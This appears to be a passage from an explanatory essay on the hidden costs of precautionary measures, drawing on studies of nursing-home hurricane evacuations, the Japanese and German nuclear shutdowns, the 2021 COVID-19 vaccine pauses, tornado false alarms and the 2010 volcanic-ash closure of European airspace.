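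Matching can balance only recorded differences, so the groups may still differ in other ways. Small effects would also be hard to detect. In an earlier analysis, *Hurricane Irma's Impact on Assisted Living Residents' Rates of Hospitalization*, Hua, Hyer and colleagues (2020) put 30-day mortality after Irma at 0.66%, which would mean only about 22 deaths among the evacuees. But if evacuation had been as deadly as it was for nursing-home residents in the Gulf storms, it would have caused 90 to 180 extra deaths within 90 days, which the researchers would very probably have noticed. The harm from evacuation therefore seems to depend heavily on who is moved.

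### The dangers of staying

At St Rita's, a nursing home in Chalmette, Louisiana, 34 residents are presumed to have drowned in Katrina after the owners reportedly refused to evacuate. A jury later acquitted the owners of negligent homicide. Another 22 people died at the Lafon nursing home, where the staff had decided to stay through the storm. Prompt help afterwards might have saved many of them. Evacuation was still worse on average in the estimates for Katrina, which include both homes.

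An average is a poor guide for a home below sea level. Suppose moving residents kills 4 in 100, and a storm surge would drown half of those who stayed. By the break-even rule, the home should evacuate if the chance of such a flood is above 8%. If the home is on high ground, where the wind might kill 1 in 100, no forecast would justify the move. Emergency managers summarize this as "run from the surge; hide from the wind". Dosa, Hyer and colleagues agree that homes at high risk of flooding should evacuate, and think those facing the stronger eastern side of a major hurricane probably should too.

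Staying can also kill people after the storm has passed. Hurricane Irma cut power to the air conditioning at the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, near Miami, but did no other damage there. Temperatures inside rose to dangerous levels, and 12 residents died. A medical examiner gave heat as the main cause of many of the deaths.

Skarha, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, studied 54,095 residents of 591 Florida nursing homes that did not evacuate for Hurricane Irma. About half of the homes lost power. Residents of those homes had 25% higher odds of dying within 7 days than residents of homes that kept power, and 12% higher odds within 30 days. Some of this difference may have other causes, because the residents who lost power were slightly older and frailer, and the researchers adjusted only for features of the home, such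 as size and quality rating. They also didn't know how long most of the outages lasted.

About 4% of Florida's nursing-home residents died in the month after Irma, so a 12% increase amounts to 4 or 5 extra deaths per 1,000 residents. Evacuation in the Gulf storms added 27 to 53 deaths per 1,000 over three months. The storms and periods differ, and many of the outages were probably short, but a typical power cut, unlike the one at Hollywood Hills, looks much less deadly than a typical evacuation.

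Another Irma study, *Association Between Exposure to Hurricane Irma and Mortality and Hospitalization* (Dosa, Skarha and colleagues, 2020), measured the combined effect of the storm, the power cuts and the evacuations on Florida nursing home residents, so it does not isolate the effect of evacuation. It compared 61,564 residents in September 2017, most of whom stayed where they were, with 61,813 in September 2015, and found 262 extra deaths within 30 days and 433 within 90. Because the study used a single comparison year, these figures may also include some ordinary variation. Even so, the 30-day figure is more than twice the 123 deaths that federal health officials attributed to Irma in the whole population of Florida.

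### Hospitals

Much less is known about hospital patients. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals* cites the Gulf nursing-home study as evidence that evacuating hospitals raises mortality, but a study of nursing homes cannot show that. The research on hospitals and hurricanes is mostly about money and logistics.

*The Economic Impact of Hurricane Evacuations on a Coastal Georgia Hospital* (Desai, Gordon and Harris, 2019) examines the evacuation plan of a 604-bed hospital in Savannah. Five days before strong winds are due, the hospital discharges about 306 patients who are well enough to go home. A day later it starts moving newborn babies, children and psychiatric patients, and three days before the winds it starts moving another 115 people. One team stays behind with patients too fragile to travel. By the time the winds arrive, the hospital has lost about $9.5 million,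 of which only about $90,000 was spent on moving patients. Most of the rest is lost income from early discharges and cancelled treatment. The cancelled treatment presumably also harms some patients' health, but nobody has measured that harm.

Seventy-two hours ahead, a hurricane has only about a 10–15% chance of striking a given place. If the hospital completed an evacuation every time it faced those odds, it would lose roughly $60 million to $95 million for each storm that hit. It can call off some evacuations as the forecast improves, but by the 72-hour mark it has already lost $7.3 million.

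Waiting to evacuate is also risky, because the roads fill up. Before Katrina, St Charles Parish Hospital, west of New Orleans, sent its sickest patients by ambulance to a hospital 320 miles away. The other patients went by school bus, got stuck in traffic and spent the storm in an emergency shelter.

### Why moving does harm

"We don't know why these deaths are occurring after evacuations," Lisa Brown, who led the dementia study, told McKnight's. Researchers have plausible explanations, drawn mostly from interviews, but have not measured how much each contributes.

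Timing is one difficulty, because homes have to decide while the storm's track is still uncertain. Hyer and Dosa say the latest safe time to start evacuating is 48 to 72 hours before landfall. As Hurricane Irma approached Miami, many homes moved their residents west. The storm then turned west, and the residents had to move again. In 2004 a home in the Tampa Bay area evacuated to Orlando, which Hurricane Charley then hit directly.

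The journey itself is hard on frail people. For *To Evacuate or Not to Evacuate*, Dosa, Grossman and colleagues (2007) interviewed 20 Louisiana administrators after Katrina and Rita. One described staff hauling 200 residents up bus steps and dragging them along the aisle, from nine in the evening until ten the next morning. Some trips lasted more than 12 hours and left residents dehydrated. Bus companies broke their contracts when drivers fled, and officials took other buses to move prisoners. During the evacuation ahead of Rita, a bus caught fire near Wilmer, Texas, and 23 care-home residents died.

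Evacuation also separates residents from familiar staff, and their medicines and records go missing. Privacy rules stop homes from labelling residents with an identity number, so when a confused resident arrives, the new staff may not know their allergies, diagnoses or prescriptions. One busload of people with Alzheimer's disease reached a home that had not been told about their condition. The residents wandered off at 3 a.m., and staff did not find the last three until that evening.

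Nursing-home residents may be evacuated to a place that is worse for them than the home. Administrators had warned for years that a school gymnasium floor was unsuitable for their residents. In 2021, 12 people died after seven nursing homes evacuated to a warehouse during Hurricane Ida. Better transport may therefore solve only part of the problem. Murakami and colleagues note that the rise in nursing-home deaths at Fukushima had no significant correlation with how far residents travelled or how often they moved.

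Good preparation probably helps, but official counts can make it look more effective than it is. Florida moved more than 10,000 residents of nursing homes and other care facilities in 2004 and reported no evacuation-related deaths. But disaster reports rarely include a resident who dies of pneumonia in another town six weeks after a move. For Katrina, the official count in Louisiana was 78 nursing-home deaths, while Dosa, Hyer and colleagues found 241 extra deaths within 90 days across the storm area.

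### Making it safer to stay

If moving residents is dangerous, and staying is dangerous mainly when the building fails, it makes sense to improve the building. After Hollywood Hills, Florida required nursing homes to have enough backup power and fuel to keep the temperature at or below 81°F (27°C) for at least 96 hours. State legislators initially estimated that this would cost the industry about $121 million over five years.

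This price seems reasonable on a rough calculation. If power loss caused all of the difference that Skarha and colleagues found, it killed about 120 residents within 30 days of Irma, with a range of about 20 to 210. Generators that prevented all those deaths would cost about $1 million per life saved in a single storm of that size, and less if they lasted through several storms. The true cost per life is probably higher, because generators would not prevent every death and some of the difference may not be due to the power cuts.

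A generator also has to work, and someone has to refuel it. After Irma, 40 Florida nursing homes and 177 assisted living communities evacuated late, most of them because their generators weren't working properly. One Louisiana administrator found that a tank of diesel lasted a day and a half. In Mississippi after Katrina, the state seized a fuel truck on its way to a large nursing home. Until the rules changed, power companies in some places gave nursing homes the same priority as day spas for restoring power, and the homes could wait two weeks for electricity.

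Hyer and Dosa also recommend partial evacuation, in which a home sends away a few residents early, such as those on dialysis, and keeps the others. The home can then empty the building faster if it later has to. Choosing whom to send is difficult. Residents with complex medical needs are most at risk in a power cut, but some of them may also be the most likely to be harmed by travel, and no study has yet compared the two risks patient by patient.

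### Pressure on the people who decide

One of the Louisiana administrators said of evacuating that "you're going to lose some residents, but if you stay, you could lose everybody". Others described themselves as damned whatever they did. Of 15 homes that evacuated before or after the storms, 6 reported deaths or illness as a result, compared with 1 of 11 that sheltered in place. The sample is tiny and the homes that left may have faced worse danger, but the difference helps explain why many administrators resented being told to go. After Gustav, many said state and local agencies had pressed them to leave.

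By the time of Hurricane Irma, some managers were evacuating against their own judgement. Peterson, Dobbs and colleagues (2021) spoke to 89 owners and managers of Florida nursing homes and assisted living communities for *You Just Forge Ahead*. One nursing-home manager had refused to evacuate for several earlier storms and had been right each time, but now expected to be "on the news and persecuted" if a resident who stayed got even a scratch. An assisted living manager in a mandatory evacuation zone thought the liability for staying would be too high. When another home asked an emergency official for fuel to carry out the evacuation he was urging, he told them they were on their own and should make sure they left.

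Evacuation orders don't always determine whether a facility evacuates. *Evacuation or Shelter in Place in Assisted Living* (Peterson, June and colleagues, 2020) reports that when Hurricane Dorian approached Florida in 2019, 12 of 66 assisted living communities under mandatory evacuation orders stayed put, while 17 of 603 not under such orders evacuated. One county issued an order on 1 September, postponed it by a day as the storm weakened, and lifted it on 4 September.

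These accounts fit a blame asymmetry, which experiments can test more directly. A drowned nursing home makes national news and may lead to a trial, whereas deaths after a transfer are scattered across several towns and look natural. But either choice can lead to lawsuits. Hyer and Dosa asked senators to consider some legal protection for homes that follow the rules, because many administrators had faced repeated lawsuits over the care they gave after Katrina.

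## Natural experiments on shutdowns, suspensions and false alarms

The hurricane studies relied on a natural experiment, because chance forecast errors helped determine which nursing homes evacuated. A sudden shutdown can also provide a natural experiment if its cause was unrelated to the outcome being studied. Renuart and Li (2024), in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, argue that Germany's reactor closures meet this condition. The government closed eight reactors in 2011 because of an accident in Japan and the protests that followed, not because of any change in German air quality. If German pollution then departed from its earlier trend, the closures are the likely cause.

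Natural experiments can detect deaths that nobody could trace individually to a protective measure, such as road deaths among Americans who avoided flying after the September 11 attacks. Any deaths from closing a nuclear plant would be similarly hard to trace, because people may die in a cold flat or from coal smoke hundreds of kilometres away.

### Cold homes in Japan

All of Japan's reactors stopped within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, and power companies replaced their output with imported fossil fuels. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used the fact that household electricity prices then rose by different amounts in different regions. Between January 2011 and December 2014 the price rose 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied on nuclear power for 28% of its electricity, and 15% in Chugoku, which had relied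 on it for 3%. The government approved price rises on the basis of the companies' costs, so differences in household demand don't explain why prices rose more in some regions.

The researchers followed 21 large cities month by month from 2007 to 2014. A 10% price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3%, with a delay of two months, and the response was stronger in winter than in summer. Cold weather also killed people: compared with an hour at 15–19°C, each extra hour below freezing raised the death rate by 0.028%, so a full day raised it by about 0.7%. To connect the two findings, they estimated an equation that in simplified form is

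log(death rate) = α × cold hours + δ × log(price) + λ × cold hours × log(price) + other factors

The key term, λ, measures how much deadlier an hour of cold becomes when electricity costs more. Each freezing hour raised mortality by 0.028%, and a 10% price rise added about 0.01 percentage points to that effect, making it roughly a third larger. Prices made no clear difference at milder temperatures, as one would expect if people were dying because they had turned down the heating.

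By this estimate, higher prices caused about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so scaling the estimate to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths over the same period.

The result assumes that nothing else made cold weather deadlier in the places and months where prices rose. Energy-saving campaigns could have done so. The researchers allowed for each city's death rate to change from year to year, but that would not remove the effect of a campaign that persuaded people to turn down the heating on cold days. Deaths caused by such a campaign would still be a result of the shutdown, though not of higher prices.

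The totals may also attribute too many deaths to the shutdown. Okinawa had no nuclear power, yet its electricity price rose by 14%, and oil cost more than $100 a barrel in 2012, mainly because of unrest in the Middle East. Some of the price rise would therefore probably have happened without the shutdown, but the calculation appears to count all of it. The national figure also depends heavily on the weather in the places the study left out, since Sapporo has about 2,000 freezing hours a year and the cities of the Tokyo region about 43. Northern households also rely more on kerosene and gas for heating. The main finding still held when Neidell and colleagues dropped the northern cities, but the estimate of 1,280 deaths in the cities studied is much more reliable than the national estimate of 4,500.

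### Coal smoke in Germany

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 and its last three reactors in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors closed in 2011 had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each power station's hourly output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable power. They then ran the model on data for 2010–2019 with and without the closures, and took the difference (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*). Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

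The often-quoted figure of 1,100 deaths a year comes from a working paper of the same title, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), which put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. Its two estimates of the cost of the deaths show how uncertain it is to infer deaths from pollution. Combining the plants' reported emissions with existing estimates of health damage gave $8.7 billion a year. Using readings from pollution monitors near the plants, and counting only people living within 20 km, gave $4.3 billion. Both methods apply death rates from other research to the extra pollution. Unlike the Japanese study, neither measures extra deaths from the country's own records.

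It is also uncertain what Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. The closures may have sped up investment in wind and solar power, in which case keeping the reactors would have meant less of both. The working paper tested this by removing 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by 2017 from the scenario without closures. The estimated annual cost of the closures fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

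Two later analyses used a different method, synthetic control, which compares a country with a weighted average of others. Renuart and Li found that German emissions of nitrogen oxides fell by 7% from 2010 to 2015, while those of their synthetic Germany fell by 14%. However, the best-fitting synthetic Germany was 65% Sweden and 35% France, neither of which burns much coal for electricity. The totals also include emissions from vehicles and farms, so the reactor shutdowns may not explain the whole gap.

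*Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) tracked carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels until 2023. Germany's excess over its synthetic counterpart grew for about six years, began to shrink in 2017 and had disappeared by 2023. The paper attributes the decline mainly to the growth of renewables. This suggests that the extra pollution was temporary, though people had already died from it. It doesn't show that the later closures were harmless, because Germany might have burned even less coal if it had kept the reactors and still built the new wind farms.

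*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, gives one of the higher estimates, 24,000 premature deaths. If that covers the 15 years to March 2026, as the group's carbon figure does, it amounts to about 1,600 a year. This may be higher than 1,100 partly because more reactors had closed by then.

### The accidents that may not have happened

Judging either country's closures requires an estimate of the accidents they prevented, and the studies are much weaker on this point. Neidell and colleagues compare the cold-weather deaths with deaths from the accident that had already happened: a projected 130 from radiation, and 1,232 that officials had linked to the evacuation by March 2015. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, concluded in its abstract that ending nuclear production had contributed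 to more deaths than the accident.

The shutdown may have killed more people than the accident at Fukushima, but it should be judged against the further accidents it could have prevented, and the researchers did not estimate that benefit. If another accident would have killed as many people as the first, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three in four years to make up for 4,500 deaths, which is hard to believe. This calculation leaves out lost homes, though, and the next accident might have been much worse. It also combines all four years of closure. Electricity prices rose mostly from 2012 to 2014, so most of the harm probably came long after the first weeks of the shutdown. In those weeks, officials knew least about the other reactors and had the best reason to stop them.

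The German working paper does include accident risk. It cites estimates that accidents and waste together cost €1–4 for each megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity. At $3 per megawatt-hour, the closures avoided only about $0.2 billion of harm a year, and even at $30 they avoided about $2 billion. The researchers also worked out how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to break even:

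break-even probability = cost of the closures / cost of an accident = $250 billion / $750 billion ≈ 0.33

The first figure is $12 billion a year over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032, when the policy is assumed to reduce nuclear production. The second is a high estimate of the cost of Fukushima. Using the published range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, at about $1.10 to the euro, lowers the break-even probability to between 9% and 25%.

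The working paper cites an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were as safe as average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was at most about 1%. Even with the lowest cost for the closures and the highest accident rate, an accident would have to cost nine or ten times the high estimate for Fukushima before the closures broke even. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that a very risk-averse government might still choose to close the plants.

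The conclusion that Germany's closures did net harm is fairly robust, but it relies on an accident rate estimated from a few events at plants of very different designs. Meltdowns, unlike winter deaths, are too rare to compare between groups in a natural experiment.

### Vaccine pauses in 2021

The hazard was easier to count when governments suspended two COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. Germany, France, Italy and Spain stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine on 15 March after reports of rare blood clots. Three days later the European Medicines Agency said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and all four countries resumed using it within ten days. By 22 March the agency had records of 86 unusual clotting cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people vaccinated in Europe. In the United States, regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April after six clotting cases in nearly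 7 million doses. When they lifted the pause ten days later, they knew of 15 cases, three of them fatal, in about 8 million doses.

A simple model gives a sense of what the delay could have cost:

deaths from delay = people who wait × days × daily risk of dying of COVID-19 × share of deaths the vaccine prevents

The table applies it to a million people at average risk, assuming that all of them wait and that the vaccine prevents 80% of deaths. The daily death rates are approximate.

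| | Italy, AstraZeneca | United States, Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Length of pause | 4 days | 10 days |
| COVID-19 deaths per million people per day | 6 | 2 |
| Deaths from delay per million people | 19 | 16 |
| Known clot deaths per million vaccinated | 0.7 (Europe as a whole) | 0.4 |

On these figures, waiting was 25 to 40 times as dangerous as the clots. But the model assumes that nobody could get a different vaccine, and in the United States most people could. The American pause would have done as much good as harm if about 97% of those affected had switched to another vaccine without delay. Fewer would have needed to switch if they were at lower risk than average, as many were by April, when a large share of the oldest Americans had already been vaccinated. The model also leaves out infections that unvaccinated people passed on, and counting them would make the pauses look worse.

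Postponing the same injections doesn't prevent any clots, so a pause helps only if officials use the time to reduce the harm. France resumed AstraZeneca injections only for people aged 55 and over, and American regulators warned doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make the vaccine-related ones worse. Most of the American cases were in women under 50, who had about 7 cases per million doses. For a young woman, avoiding the vaccine linked to these cases made sense if she could easily get another, but not if it meant a long wait.

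The effect on public confidence is harder to establish. In polls in the four large European countries, many more people considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe after the suspensions. But the clots would have made news anyway, and Britain and Belgium, which kept using the vaccine that March, are imperfect comparisons because their residents heard the same news. In the United States, daily vaccinations peaked at about the time of the pause and then fell. Critics blamed the pause, although the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had their shots by then. Officials who defended the pause argued that visible caution would preserve trust in the wider programme. Their argument has some support, since Americans afterwards trusted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine much less than its rivals but mostly still trusted the rivals. Because the pause applied to the whole country at once, nobody can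 say how much confidence would have fallen without it.

### Tornado warnings

A tornado warning briefly shuts down ordinary life, which has a cost even when people respond properly. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004, Americans annually spent 234 million person-hours under warnings, time worth $2.7 billion. Most warnings are false alarms (74% over one five-year period), so forecasters have long worried that people will start to ignore them.

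*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The pattern held for ratios calculated over larger or smaller areas and longer or shorter periods.

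This can be an effect of false alarms only if places with many of them aren't more dangerous for some other reason not included in the model, such as weaker houses or more tornadoes at night. The casualty figures also don't record whether anyone ignored a warning.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) studied residents of the southeastern United States and found no sign that a county's actual false-alarm ratio affected whether people took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Other survey research has found a link between the actual ratio and how people respond. The casualty effect may be real, but the usual explanation, that people keep count of false alarms and learn to ignore the siren, looks too simple.

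Tornadoes are common enough for researchers to estimate the harm from both false alarms and late warnings, which nobody can do for reactor accidents. Simmons and Sutter found that the two effects were about equal in size, so warning more readily would save about as many lives by catching more tornadoes as it would lose by producing more false alarms. Better forecasting can reduce both errors, and they estimate that the fall in the national false-alarm ratio over the period cut deaths by 4–11%.

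According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters had since raised their threshold for issuing warnings while their skill stayed the same, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his earlier estimates suggest that raising the threshold without improving forecasts would save few lives, if any.

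## The 2010 closure of European airspace over volcanic ash

In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull drifted over some of the world's busiest airspace. Aviation authorities followed a rule to keep aircraft out of all volcanic ash, and within three days more than three-quarters of Europe's flights had stopped. On the sixth day they replaced the rule with a limit on ash concentration. People still disagree about whether the closure was an overreaction.

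### Ash, engines and the rule of avoiding all ash

Volcanic ash consists of tiny fragments of glass, minerals and rock. Reichardt (2018) explains in *Ash and Aviation in Europe* that ash melts at about 1,100°C, while jet engines run at about 1,400°C. Particles therefore melt in the combustion chamber and solidify on the parts behind it, restricting airflow until the engine surges or stops. If the engine cools as the aircraft glides down, some of the coating may shatter and the engine may restart. Ash also scours windscreens. Pilots get little warning, because weather radar detects moisture and ash is dry.

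*Volcanic Ash in the Atmosphere and Risks for Civil Aviation* (Alexander, 2013) describes the two best-known near-disasters. In June 1982, a British Airways jumbo jet flew into ash from Galunggung, a volcano in Indonesia, and all four engines stopped. It glided for 12 minutes and fell 7,000 metres before the crew restarted the engines and landed at Jakarta, almost unable to see out of the cockpit. In December 1989, a KLM jumbo jet lost all four engines in ash from Mount Redoubt in Alaska. The crew restarted them below about 4,000 metres, but the damage cost $80 million.

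Distance did not guarantee safety. Ash from Redoubt cut the power of one engine on an aircraft over Texas, 5,400 km from the volcano. However, Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE, 2010) counted more than 126 encounters with ash since 1935, none of which ended in a crash.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, wrote in its 2007 manual that there were "no agreed values of ash concentration which constitute a hazard" to jet engines. Its advice at any concentration was "AVOID AVOID AVOID". In practice the limit was slightly above zero, at 0.2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air (mg/m³). A forecasting centre in London mapped the areas where it expected more ash than that, and authorities treated the edge of each area as the edge of the cloud.

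This rule cost little as long as aircraft could fly around the ash, and nobody had much reason to look for a better one. Reichardt points out that airlines lost revenue when they avoided ash, while engine makers usually paid for repairs when aircraft flew through it. An engine maker that paid for tests and found some ash tolerable would have helped the airlines but raised its own repair bills. In 2008 Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, rehearsed for an ash cloud over Britain, Ireland, France and the Low Countries. Its planners assumed that nobody would fly through ash, and the exercise led to no further precautions.

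### From 14 to 20 April

Alexander gives Eurocontrol's figures for each day. Times are Central European.

| Date | Flights in Europe | Fall from normal | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | 28,087 | None | The explosive eruption begins at about 7 a.m.; Norway and Scotland restrict flights |
| 15 April | 20,842 | 27% | Britain bans all but emergency flights; Ireland, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands close their airspace |
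| 16 April | 11,659 | 59% | Germany and countries in eastern and southern Europe start closing theirs |
| 17 April | 5,335 | 77% | Closures spread to France, northern Italy and Ukraine; plans to reopen parts of British, Dutch and German airspace fail |
| 18 April | 5,204 | 79% | Several countries reopen their airspace above 6,000 metres |
| 19 April | 9,330 | 67% | Aviation agencies and industry agree to allow flights through thin ash |
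| 20 April | 13,101 | 52% | New procedures start at 6 a.m.; Britain reopens at 8 p.m. |

Officials had good reason for caution on 15 April. NILU (2012), a Norwegian air-research institute, reports that ash had crossed more than 1,000 km of sea and covered southern Norway, Denmark and parts of Sweden. According to FlightGlobal, the authorities learned the same day that five Finnish air force fighters from a base north of Helsinki had returned from flying with what looked like severe ash damage to some of their engines. The Flight Safety Foundation counts four damaged aircraft.

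Over the next few days airlines ran test flights, and none reported damage. The head of the Association of European Airlines cited these flights to argue against the ban, and Spiked's *This shutdown is about more than volcanic ash* (2010) accused officials of "worst-case thinking". Alexander dates the first experimental flights to 20 April, which must be too late, since FlightGlobal reports that officials discussed the airlines' results in a videoconference on 19 April. The officials also had readings from a British research aircraft, which had found enough ash in some sectors to endanger flights.

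Borenstein (2010) reported in *To fly through ash or not?* that on 20 April experts still did not know what density of ash was dangerous or how much ash was in any one place along the air routes. The test flights couldn't establish what density was dangerous, because a plane that landed safely might have missed the ash.

### How regulators chose a limit

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority asked the London forecasters to redraw their maps with several limits on ash concentration. The line between 1 and 2 mg/m³ happened to run across Heathrow. Rory Clarkson, an engineer at engine maker Rolls-Royce, told Morton (2017), in *Of airplanes and ash clouds*, that a limit of 1 mg/m³ would have kept Heathrow closed and let aircraft land at Gatwick but not take off. A limit of 2 mg/m³ opened both airports, he said, "so that's where they drew the line".

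The authority then asked engine manufacturers whether 2 mg/m³ was safe. They had no tests at that concentration, so they looked at old reports of engines that had stopped in flight. Those engines were thought to have encountered ash at about 2 g/m³, a thousand times the proposed limit. On 20 April the manufacturers agreed that engines could tolerate 2 mg/m³ without catastrophic failure if airlines maintained them properly and pilots avoided visible ash.

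Alexander calls the old and new limits "entirely arbitrary". That fairly describes how officials arrived at the new number, but a thousandfold margin is still evidence that it was safe. Reichardt reports, however, that Rolls-Royce later found that the estimate of how much ash had stopped the engines in 1982 was too high, so the real margin was smaller. A forecast of 2 mg/m³ could also be badly wrong. Larry Mastin, who models ash clouds at the US Geological Survey, told Morton that modellers were not confident enough to say where the line between safe and unsafe air lay.

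The Uehiro Centre's *Did Eyjafjallajokull Kill the Precautionary Principle?* (2010) argues that any limit above zero accepts some risk for the benefits of flying, and that regulators had therefore switched from precaution to an implicit weighing of costs and benefits. The maps of Heathrow support this reading, since officials first worked out what limit would restore most of the benefit and then asked whether the risk was tolerable.

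A manager at Britain's air traffic control company told FlightGlobal that in a perfect world the decision to reopen airspace might have come about 24 hours earlier. At the height of the closure, that would have prevented nearly 20,000 flight cancellations. Engine tests before the eruption could have prevented more.

### What the closure cost

Airlines cancelled about 108,000 flights in the week, 48% of European traffic. This disrupted the plans of about 10.5 million passengers and cost the airlines about $1.7 billion in revenue, according to Alexander. CORDIS's *Clipping wings when volcanoes erupt* (2011) puts the cost to the industry at about €2.5 billion, and Reichardt puts the economic damage worldwide at $5 billion. Alexander also cites a range of €1.7 billion to €3.3 billion for the April disruption, but elsewhere attributes the higher figure to a month of losses at nine national airlines,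 so it may cover more than the closure.

Some of the harm was not financial. Patients in Europe waited dangerously long for bone marrow from North American donors. Many travellers also went by road, which is normally more dangerous than flying, but Alexander gives no estimate of extra road deaths.

The break-even rule gives a rough idea of how dangerous flying would have had to be for the closure to break even. Suppose a crash kills 200 people and destroys an aircraft worth $130 million. At the UK transport department's value of £1.22 million per death, a crash costs about $500 million. The closure would then have had to prevent about three crashes to make up for $1.7 billion in lost revenue, or ten to make up for $5 billion. That is one crash for every 11,000 to 32,000 cancelled flights. If the value per death were three times as high, as the J-value method implies, the closure would have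 had to prevent one to four crashes.

An official on 15 April could reasonably have feared several crashes, because one cloud can threaten many aircraft at once. A few dozen uneventful test flights could not rule out a risk of one in 11,000. Showing that the risk was lower required knowing how much ash was in the air and how much an engine could withstand.

### Two verdicts

Critics of the closure focus on how little was known about safe ash levels. Brooker (2010), in *Fear in a Handful of Dust*, concludes that aircraft stopped flying because nobody had the statistical and test data needed to set those levels. Brannigan (2017), who was stuck in Frankfurt as a "volcano refugee", describes a "slow motion regulatory science disaster" in *Alice's Adventures in Volcano Land*. Physics Today's *Why aviation industry has cloudy knowledge of risks from volcanic ash* (2010) cites a report that the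 ban was based partly on wind-tunnel data that might not apply to northern Europe.

Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues (2011) give the main scientific defence of the closure in *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles*. They collected ash on 15 April, about 55 km east of the crater, and compared it with ash from 27 April, when glacial meltwater no longer reached the magma. The water had made the early eruption explosive and its ash unusually fine. At least 20% of the early ash by mass was smaller than 10 micrometres, against less than 2% of the later ash. Particles this small can stay in the air for days.

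The early ash particles were harder than an aircraft's windows, paint and aluminium, and their edges were still sharp after two weeks of stirring in water. The glass in the ash began to soften at about 890°C and had melted completely by 1,147°C, well below the temperature inside a jet engine. Gislason and colleagues conclude that concerns for air transport were "well grounded". ScienceNordic's *Air-traffic shutdown justified* (2011) more bluntly presents the study as a vindication of the closure.

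The laboratory findings are compatible with the critics' argument, because they show what a particle can do to an aircraft, while the critics wanted to know how many particles an aircraft would meet and how many it could survive. Gislason and colleagues did not measure concentrations over Europe. They did consider dilution when discussing human health, noting that much of the ash was fine enough to inhale, but that the plume had thinned so much by the time it reached Europe that a real health risk would have required long exposure to higher concentrations. Their samples can't be used to determine whether the plume was also too thin to endanger engines. The study is good evidence for keeping aircraft away from the dense plume near Iceland, but much weaker evidence for closing airports in Italy.

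### Simulated flights through the cloud

Prata, Kristiansen and colleagues, in *Ash Metrics for European and Trans-Atlantic Air Routes During the Eyjafjallajökull Eruption*, later estimated how much ash aircraft would have met. They combined satellite observations with a model of how the ash spread, then simulated flights on 64 routes, departing every hour from 15 April to 23 May. For each flight they calculated

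dosage = concentration of ash × time spent in it

added up along the route. Rolls-Royce advises that two hours in 2 mg/m³ should not significantly reduce safety margins if airlines take the right precautions. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so this dosage is 0.002 × 7,200, or 14.4 gram-seconds per cubic metre.

None of the simulated flights received a dosage above 10, and most received less than 1. Dosages were low mainly because most of the ash was below 25,000 feet and airliners cruise higher. A flight from Iceland to Stockholm on 15 April would have received a dosage of 0.47 at its planned altitude of 35,000 feet, nearly all of it during the descent. At 18,500 feet, the same flight would have received about 33, more than twice the Rolls-Royce figure.

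The timing also weakens the case for the closure. In the first week, ash dosages were highest early on 15 April, mainly on routes to and from Iceland, and were much lower from the 16th, but cancellations did not peak until the 18th.

The simulation is very uncertain because estimates of the fine ash the volcano released range from about 11 million to 70 million tonnes. Prata and colleagues used a source estimate from the same research that produced the lower figure. If the higher figure is right and dosages rise in proportion, most flights would still have stayed below about 6, but the worst could have far exceeded 14.4. The acceptable dosage is also uncertain.

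The ash was probably dangerous near Iceland and at lower altitudes on the first day or so, and harmless to airliners across most of the closed area for most of the week. In hindsight, much of the closure was a false alarm. That doesn't make the decision on 15 April wrong, since officials had neither the simulation nor the Rolls-Royce guidance. Keeping the high-altitude airspace closed through the weekend was harder to justify, and by 18 April several governments had stopped doing so.

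### After the zero limit

The return to flying went well. Marianne Guffanti of the US Geological Survey told Morton that airlines had found ash deposits in engines in about ten cases but had noticed no trouble in flight. This is only weak support for the new limit, because the hazard was also shrinking. Gislason and colleagues report that ash production fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier rate after 18 April. Nobody knows what would have happened if regulators had applied the 2 mg/m³ limit on the first day, and one eruption can't show how many crashes the old rule would prevent over decades. The eruption did show that the old rule was unworkable once ash covered a continent, and that regulators could agree on an alternative within a week.

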